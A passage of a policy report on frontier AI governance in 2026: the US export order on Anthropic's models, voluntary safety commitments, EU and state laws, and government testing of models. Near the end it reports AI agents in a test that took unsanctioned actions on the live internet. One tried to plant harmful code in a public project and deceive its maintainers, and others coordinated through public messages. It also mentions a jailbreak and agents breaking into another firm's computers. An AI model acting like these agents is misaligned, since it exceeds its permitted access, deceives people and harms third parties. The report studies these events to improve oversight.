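The government's best defence is that it could not know this on 12 June. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable's users. Someone who found one gap might soon have found a wider one. If the Amazon technique had opened up a broad range of attacks, waiting a few days could have allowed serious harm. Anthropic says nobody had found such a "universal" jailbreak, although outside testers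 and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying before the release. It argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow weakness, no developer could release anything.

Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or, in some cases, shares it with a foreign national in the United States. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

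According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might help military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The second is a poor fit because the order applied to Canadians and Britons as well as Russians.

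It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. A customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which implies that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

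The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt software in the form a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't turn a program into an export, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't either. Lawfare thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework, but it was writing before the letter became public. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

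On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) described the organisations as American firms. On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The lawsuit had not settled whether the order was legal.

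The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The company promised to:

- give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them;
- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
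- set aside staff and computing power for joint research and government tests;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

In less than three weeks the government had obtained a technical change and several written promises, far more than Canada got from its summons. But some of the promises extended what Anthropic was already doing, since American officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to argue that the original release was reckless.

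The order probably influenced other companies too. Mayer Brown reported that another developer announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners. An executive order of 2 June had set up this kind of cooperation as voluntary, but after what had happened to Anthropic, a company would have thought harder before declining.

A published threshold for suspending a model might have made the shutdown unnecessary. Anthropic has proposed that the industry score each jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. Officials could agree in advance that a low score means a repair within days and a very high score means suspension.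 Anthropic already supports a government power to block unsafe models, and it wants the law to set out a transparent process for using that power.

### What the order cost America's allies

The order caused little immediate disruption abroad because Fable had been on sale for only a few days and few organisations had Mythos. Key was more worried that Britain had learned it could lose a technology without notice. She thought that if the order had come a year later, after banks and public services had built the model into their systems, the effect could have been like a major cloud failure, but one intended by the government.

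American organisations also regained access to Mythos before allied ones, and on 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the government about the foreign partners in its programme. Some of those partners would have been using the model to look for weaknesses in their own defences. A restriction meant to prevent cyber attacks can make allied networks easier to attack if it lasts long enough. The order led G7 leaders to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme within days.

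The shutdown may eventually hurt the United States as well, if customers who fear another one look for suppliers in other countries. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) describes the American attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. Similar software soon became available around the world, and the controls held back American companies without really improving security. Frontier models are easier to control for now, because developers keep the weights on their own computers and most attackers couldn't afford the hardware to run a stolen copy. That advantage shrinks as Chinese developers publish better models that need less computing power. Tech Policy Press called export controls a "blunt tool", and this one will also become less effective each time Washington uses it, if allies respond by buying elsewhere.

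A country without a frontier developer has the most leverage before it depends on a model. When it negotiates a large public contract, it can ask for testing rights, notice of withdrawal and help switching suppliers. No contract would have kept Fable running in London on 12 June, because Anthropic had to obey American law. But a ministry that had already tested a replacement could have switched to it that evening, and could be firmer in its next negotiation with Anthropic.

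## Getting promises in writing, and when to legislate

Anthropic made its promises to the Commerce Department in June 2026 under an order that had already shut down its best models. Governments rarely have that much leverage, so they more often ask for voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. The White House collected a large set of these in 2023 and another in 2026, and Britain and South Korea collected a set in 2024.

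### Three sets of promises

**The White House commitments of 2023.** In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year after the first group. The companies promised to:

- let their own staff and outsiders attack new models in search of faults ("red-teaming");
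- share information about dangers with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark sound and images that AI has made;
- publish what their models can and can't do;
- study the risks to society;
- put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could have signed without taking on any obligations. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points to a larger flaw, the lack of any way to monitor the promises. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments. The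 companies had said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

**The Seoul commitments of 2024.** Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, with 16 signatories from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in the month of the summit.

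The full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company can't keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach later if it publicly explains why. No outside body checks the frameworks, and a company that publishes nothing faces no penalty.

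**The White House Accord on Super Intelligence.** On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Vice President JD Vance presented it as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

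1. It monitors its models during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any faults.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company deals with the problems.

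The promise about hacking is more precise than anything in the 2023 list. If a company's agents break into another firm's computers, as OpenAI's did in July, the company has clearly broken its promise. The promise of an audit is less precise. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and none of the four layers requires it to publish the findings.

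The accord originally had no deadlines. Officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker promise about the board committee, which they "will aim to" have meet by 31 January.

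| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, almost all American | 20 companies, including three Chinese ones | 6 American companies |
| Main promise | Test, protect and report on new models | Publish a framework and stop if risks exceed its thresholds | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | December 2026 and January 2027 |
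| Who checks | Nobody | Anyone who reads the framework | An auditor, reporting to the board |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

### Whether companies keep their word

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed study of the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect staff who might steal weights. For each of the 16 signatories, they looked for evidence in the company's own documents published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

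The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section, but only 17% matches the results it describes. Three companies met two indicators, so the remaining two must have met one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

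These scores measure public evidence, and a company may do more than it discloses. It has a good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, because the details would help someone steal them. The 2023 text also required public reporting under only one of its eight headings, so companies didn't break a promise by not reporting on the other seven. A regulator with access to the companies' offices might therefore have found better compliance than Wang and colleagues did.

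The method can also score a company too generously. The researchers accepted a company's own documents as proof, and gave credit for constructive steps even when its other actions worked against the commitment. Companies that made no audio or visual models automatically passed the indicators on marking such content, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything, because a company that already ran red-team exercises before July 2023 got the same credit as one that started because the White House asked.

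It's easier to see whether a company kept the main Seoul commitment, because that only requires checking whether it published a framework. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's separate list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts those two as failures, for a total of eight, including all three Chinese signatories.

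A company can publish a framework without promising much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores were to be expected in a field this young, since aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. The wording is harder to excuse, because most of the companies said they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". Several also measured their own risks against those of their competitors. If every company measures risk this way, they can all become less safe without breaking a promise.

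The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how loosely worded promises can lead to disagreement over whether they were kept. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Critics thought the document was late and lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said the first release was experimental, it had tested the model beforehand, and it had kept its commitments.

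The Seoul text can't settle the argument. It requires companies to report publicly on what their models can do, but it sets no deadline and doesn't define whether an experimental version counts as a release. Google may well have done the tests on time, but people used the model for weeks without being able to read the results, and the parliamentarians could only complain. A sentence requiring publication by the day members of the public first get access would have prevented most of the dispute.

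Companies have been slow to keep private promises too. Four developers agreed at Bletchley Park to let Britain's institute test their models before release. Almost six months later, three had yet to do so, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made one of the firmest promises of any developer. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before its models reached the next level.

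Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the employee who led the rewrite said that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. The employee also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to stop.

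The new policy replaces the pledge with a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. These are useful additions, and a report a company actually writes may be worth more than a pause it would never have carried out. But a risk report can describe a serious danger without requiring anyone to pause. By 8 July the company had amended the policy four more times, so an outsider who wants to hold it to its commitments must first check which version applies.

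It's unclear whether the change broke the Seoul commitments. Anthropic had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't reduce enough, and a policy without a firm pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with that. But the commitments also allow companies to change their approach if they explain why, which Anthropic did. A pledge to pause doesn't restrict a company until a model reaches the threshold, so it gives the public very little protection if the company can drop it before then.

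The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

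The grades reflect how safe the experts consider each company's practices, so a company can get an F without having broken a promise. DeepSeek, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey, so the index is more likely to have missed things they do in private. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that publish their weights. These objections don't affect the finding on pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

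### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these promises into duties. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to document it, give information to businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk", must also test them, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

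The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

The Act sets duties as broad as "reduce the risks", so a code of practice adds the detail. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies and campaigners, and published it in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The code is stricter than the Seoul text because it requires companies to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that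 the model hasn't reached yet.

Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still meet their legal duties under the Act, and they need another way to show that they comply where they haven't signed the relevant part of the code. Mistral signed, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that neither METR nor the Future of Life Institute could see. This is one way a study of public documents can understate compliance.

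The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion last year could be fined up to €600 million. For developers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

Even a €600 million fine is only 11 days' turnover for the larger company. If it thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, the expected fine would be €60 million, and it might still skip a test that would delay a profitable release. The power to take a model off the market is a stronger deterrent, because a company of that size that earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU could lose up to €4 billion a year.

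### What the American states require

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to METR, these developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also requires a report on each new frontier model and protects employee whistleblowers.

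This makes a company's own promises partly enforceable. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, although Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what counts as one. A company with revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Holding companies to their promises also gives them a reason to promise less, and the law lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

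New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law, but it sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

Two Illinois laws instead regulate particular uses of AI. One forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and the other bars companies from offering AI as a therapist. Rules like these are easier to write, because legislators can name the harm and the person responsible. They don't help much with cyber attacks or loss of control, where the damage may come from a criminal who ignores the rules or from a model that its developer is still testing.

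| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to remove a model | Yes, from the EU market | No | No |
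| Start of enforcement | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### The case for voluntary terms

The clearest advantage of written promises is speed. The White House got the first seven companies to sign in 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Companies can still be slow to do what they promised. They committed to safety frameworks in May 2024, but more than half of the published frameworks date from 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

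Technical change is another reason to avoid fixed rules. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add them as the technology changed. A company can revise its own framework quickly. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether a change is a sensible update or a retreat. The EU tries to get the benefits of both fixed and flexible rules by putting the broad duties in the law and the technical detail in the code, which is easier to revise.

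Supporters of voluntary terms also worry about competition. Trump's warning that strict rules would let China catch up has some merit, but the competition argument is much weaker when the rules cover companies that sell in the same market. Anthropic said it gave up its pledge because its rivals weren't bound by anything similar, and a law that bound them all would remove that reason. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubted that a single company could slow down without regulation.

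Finally, voluntary terms keep companies involved. The Seoul commitments brought in developers from China, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, which no single legislature could have done. Companies may also talk more openly to officials who can't fine them. A strict law can drive products away. In 2024 Meta said it would keep its next multimodal models out of the EU because European rules were too unpredictable. But signing a commitment achieves little if the company then ignores it, and all three Chinese signatories had failed to publish a framework by late 2025.

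### The case for law

Most of the burden of voluntary terms falls on the companies that take them seriously. The difference between 74% and 41% in the study by Wang and colleagues suggests that some signatories did much more than others, or at least disclosed much more. A company that delays a release to finish its tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Equal legal duties would remove that advantage, provided that the regulator enforces them against everyone.

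Penalties give safety teams an argument to use with colleagues who want to release a product. Some evidence suggests that even the prospect of enforcement helps. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It also found that these documents sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The laws seem to have improved the companies' documentation, but it's too early to know whether they have made the models safer. Mistral came last in the institute's index despite being based in the EU, but the institute stopped collecting evidence in June, two months before the Commission could fine anyone.

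A law is also harder to abandon than a promise. Anthropic could remove its pledge by publishing a new document, but neither it nor the other three companies that weakened their pledges can remove a duty under the AI Act. Legislators can still weaken a law, as companies often urge them to, but only in public and by a vote. The strength of this protection depends on who writes the standard. Where the law only enforces a company's own framework, as in California, the company keeps most of its freedom to weaken its commitments.

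Wang and colleagues found little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better, because most rules of both kinds are so new. This lack of evidence makes it risky to legislate on everything at once, but it is a weaker objection to requiring what some developers already do. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, such as audits and clear responsibility for decisions, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. In risk analysis, the best practices together would score only 39%.

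Governments could legislate now to require a named risk officer, an internal audit, an independent evaluator and a report on each model by the day of its release, because an inspector can check all of these without first determining how dangerous a model is. Numerical limits on risk are less ready for legislation because developers and regulators still don't know how to measure risk well enough. A voluntary commitment with a review date is a reasonable start for those limits.

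The accord of September 2026 covers much of the same ground, and its signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. If all six companies have an auditor and working controls by the end of January 2027, they will find it hard to argue that such a law would be impractical, but if several miss the dates, Congress will have a good reason to stop relying on promises. Somebody outside the companies has to be able to tell whether they met the dates. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a progress report within six months of making a commitment, which for the accord would mean by 29 March 2027.

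## Arranging for governments to test models

Testing whether a model can break into a computer network is harder for a government than checking whether a company published a report on time, because the government needs access to the model, staff who know how such attacks work, and a safe place to run the test. Several governments have set up institutes to do this testing, but most of them can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

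### From agreement to publication

Testing starts with an agreement on what the developer will share and when. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let officials test models before and after release. The center already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as The Decoder reported in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

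The two sides then agree on the form of access. Testing through an ordinary customer account shows how well the safeguards work, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers therefore often give the American centre versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute can switch off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests.

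Next, the testers choose their tests. They need some that the models have never seen, because a model may do well on a published test if its training included the questions. In October 2026 Scale AI presented DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the American centre. The answers could serve either good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the roughly 30 models Scale tried were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. The models usually answered even when they identified a risk of misuse. An official would still have to judge how much a correct answer would help someone without a laboratory.

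Developers don't want competitors to see their unreleased models, and governments don't want criminals to read a list of the models' weaknesses, so the American agreements allow tests on classified systems. Testers also have to stop a model from doing damage during tests, which Britain's institute failed to do fully in July 2026.

Testers then tell the developer what they found, ideally with enough time to fix any problems before release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that the American centre found.

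The last step is publication. The British institute publishes summaries that include numbers and describe the method. In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer.

### Who does the testing

The European Union's AI Office is the only one of these five bodies with a clear legal right to examine a model.

| Body | Right to test an unreleased model | Examples of its work |
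|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Developer's consent | Studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Developer's consent | Completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Developer's consent | Helped to lead a joint test across languages |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Developer's consent | Took part in a joint test of AI agents |
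| EU AI Office | EU AI Act, with enforcement since August 2026 | Helped to run the cybersecurity part of the same joint test |

A developer's consent matters less for models whose weights are public. Any institute can, for example, download one of the leading Chinese models and test it for as long as it likes.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. The American centre had about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) compared the centre's regular allocation of $10 million a year with a British budget about eight times as large. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

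Japan's institute belongs to a public agency for information technology. Canada launched its own institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, so the institute's annual budget is a little smaller than the American centre's.

The American centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. By October the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could now soften or suppress a finding. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money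 and attention.

The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it has close ties to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The two companies' documents include no findings from the American centre, but some of its work is classified, so it may do more than the documents show. It still has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

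### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump set out the American approach to testing new models in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to do two things.

One was to create a classified process to measure how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

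The other was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose the partners who get the model early.

The 30 days therefore end when the company releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a company gave a model to banks and power companies a month before releasing it to the public, officials could have about 60 days with it before the public release.

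The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory and a later one asked for 90 days. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that officials could use even the voluntary version against companies in conflict with the administration, because officials would help decide who gets a new model first.

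The order also bases its threshold on cyber ability, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help a novice make a biological weapon. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work and only consult the Commerce Department, whose staff have tested models for years. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new assessments might still build on the centre's existing ones, which also cover biological and chemical risks.

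The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the measures or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is a case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to score just under the threshold. That doesn't explain why the framework's rules are also secret, and keeping them secret leaves the public unable to tell whether a company has taken part.

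### What Britain found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes two ways the institute tested the model. In the first, the model had to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level versions of this exercise, which no model could complete before April 2025.

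The second test was a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from first exploration to complete takeover. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The model did not finish a separate simulation of an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial part, so the institute also cautioned that this result did not show how well the model could attack industrial equipment.

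The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no staff defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model, which took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

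Ten attempts are too few to show much on their own. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at the first simulation and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The industrial simulation is better evidence of an improvement, because no model had finished it before. Either way, the government had to revise its view a few weeks after testing one version of the model, even though no new product had gone on sale.

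The same report estimated how quickly these abilities were growing. For each model, the institute worked out the length of task it could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than either trend predicted.

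The institute could not measure the limit of Mythos Preview's abilities, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and the model solved all six every time. The institute is now building harder simulations with active defences.

### Ten runs out of 122

The institute's own testing went wrong in July 2026. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an old simulated network with a new one. It had given the models open access to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as it usually did. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

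According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, agents (models that work through a task on their own over many steps) took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers, one of whom spotted the code and rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real harm. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

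Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, which is an estimate of how often this would happen if the institute repeated the exercise under the same conditions. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 4% to 14%, so the true rate could be half the observed rate or well above it.

The rate also varied widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 it took part in (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run out of 35 (3%), and the other five models had none in 44 runs between them.

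Those 44 clean runs don't show that the five models are safe. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs. The chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without an incident is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

> 0.99ⁿ

If a model fails in 1% of runs, a test of 44 independent runs has a 64% chance of finding no failures. That chance is still 29% with 122 runs and falls below 5% only at 299. A developer who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 independent runs without a failure. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000.

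The July runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions the institute catalogued came from a single line of activity by one agent, so the ten runs are closer to a few linked events than to ten separate ones. A mistake in the instructions also led agents in several runs to believe they couldn't solve the task within its intended limits, and runs that share a fault like this tend to fail together.

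If these links meant that 122 runs gave only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 4% to 18%, and the developer would need about 600 clean runs instead of 300. Testers can reduce the problem by giving each run new accounts, wiping everything the previous run left behind and keeping agents from contacting one another.

The 8.2% figure also doesn't measure how likely a commercial product is to behave this way, because the filters were off, the task was very hard, and nobody had told the agents to stay off parts of the internet or to avoid deceiving people. But the faulty instructions don't explain all of the behavior, because some agents behaved this way even when they had all they needed to solve the task properly.

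The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. It also plans to have METR review the incident. Other governments could adopt the same precautions before they test similar models, since an institute that harms a stranger's computer while looking for dangerous behaviour will struggle to defend its work.

### Choices in the arrangement

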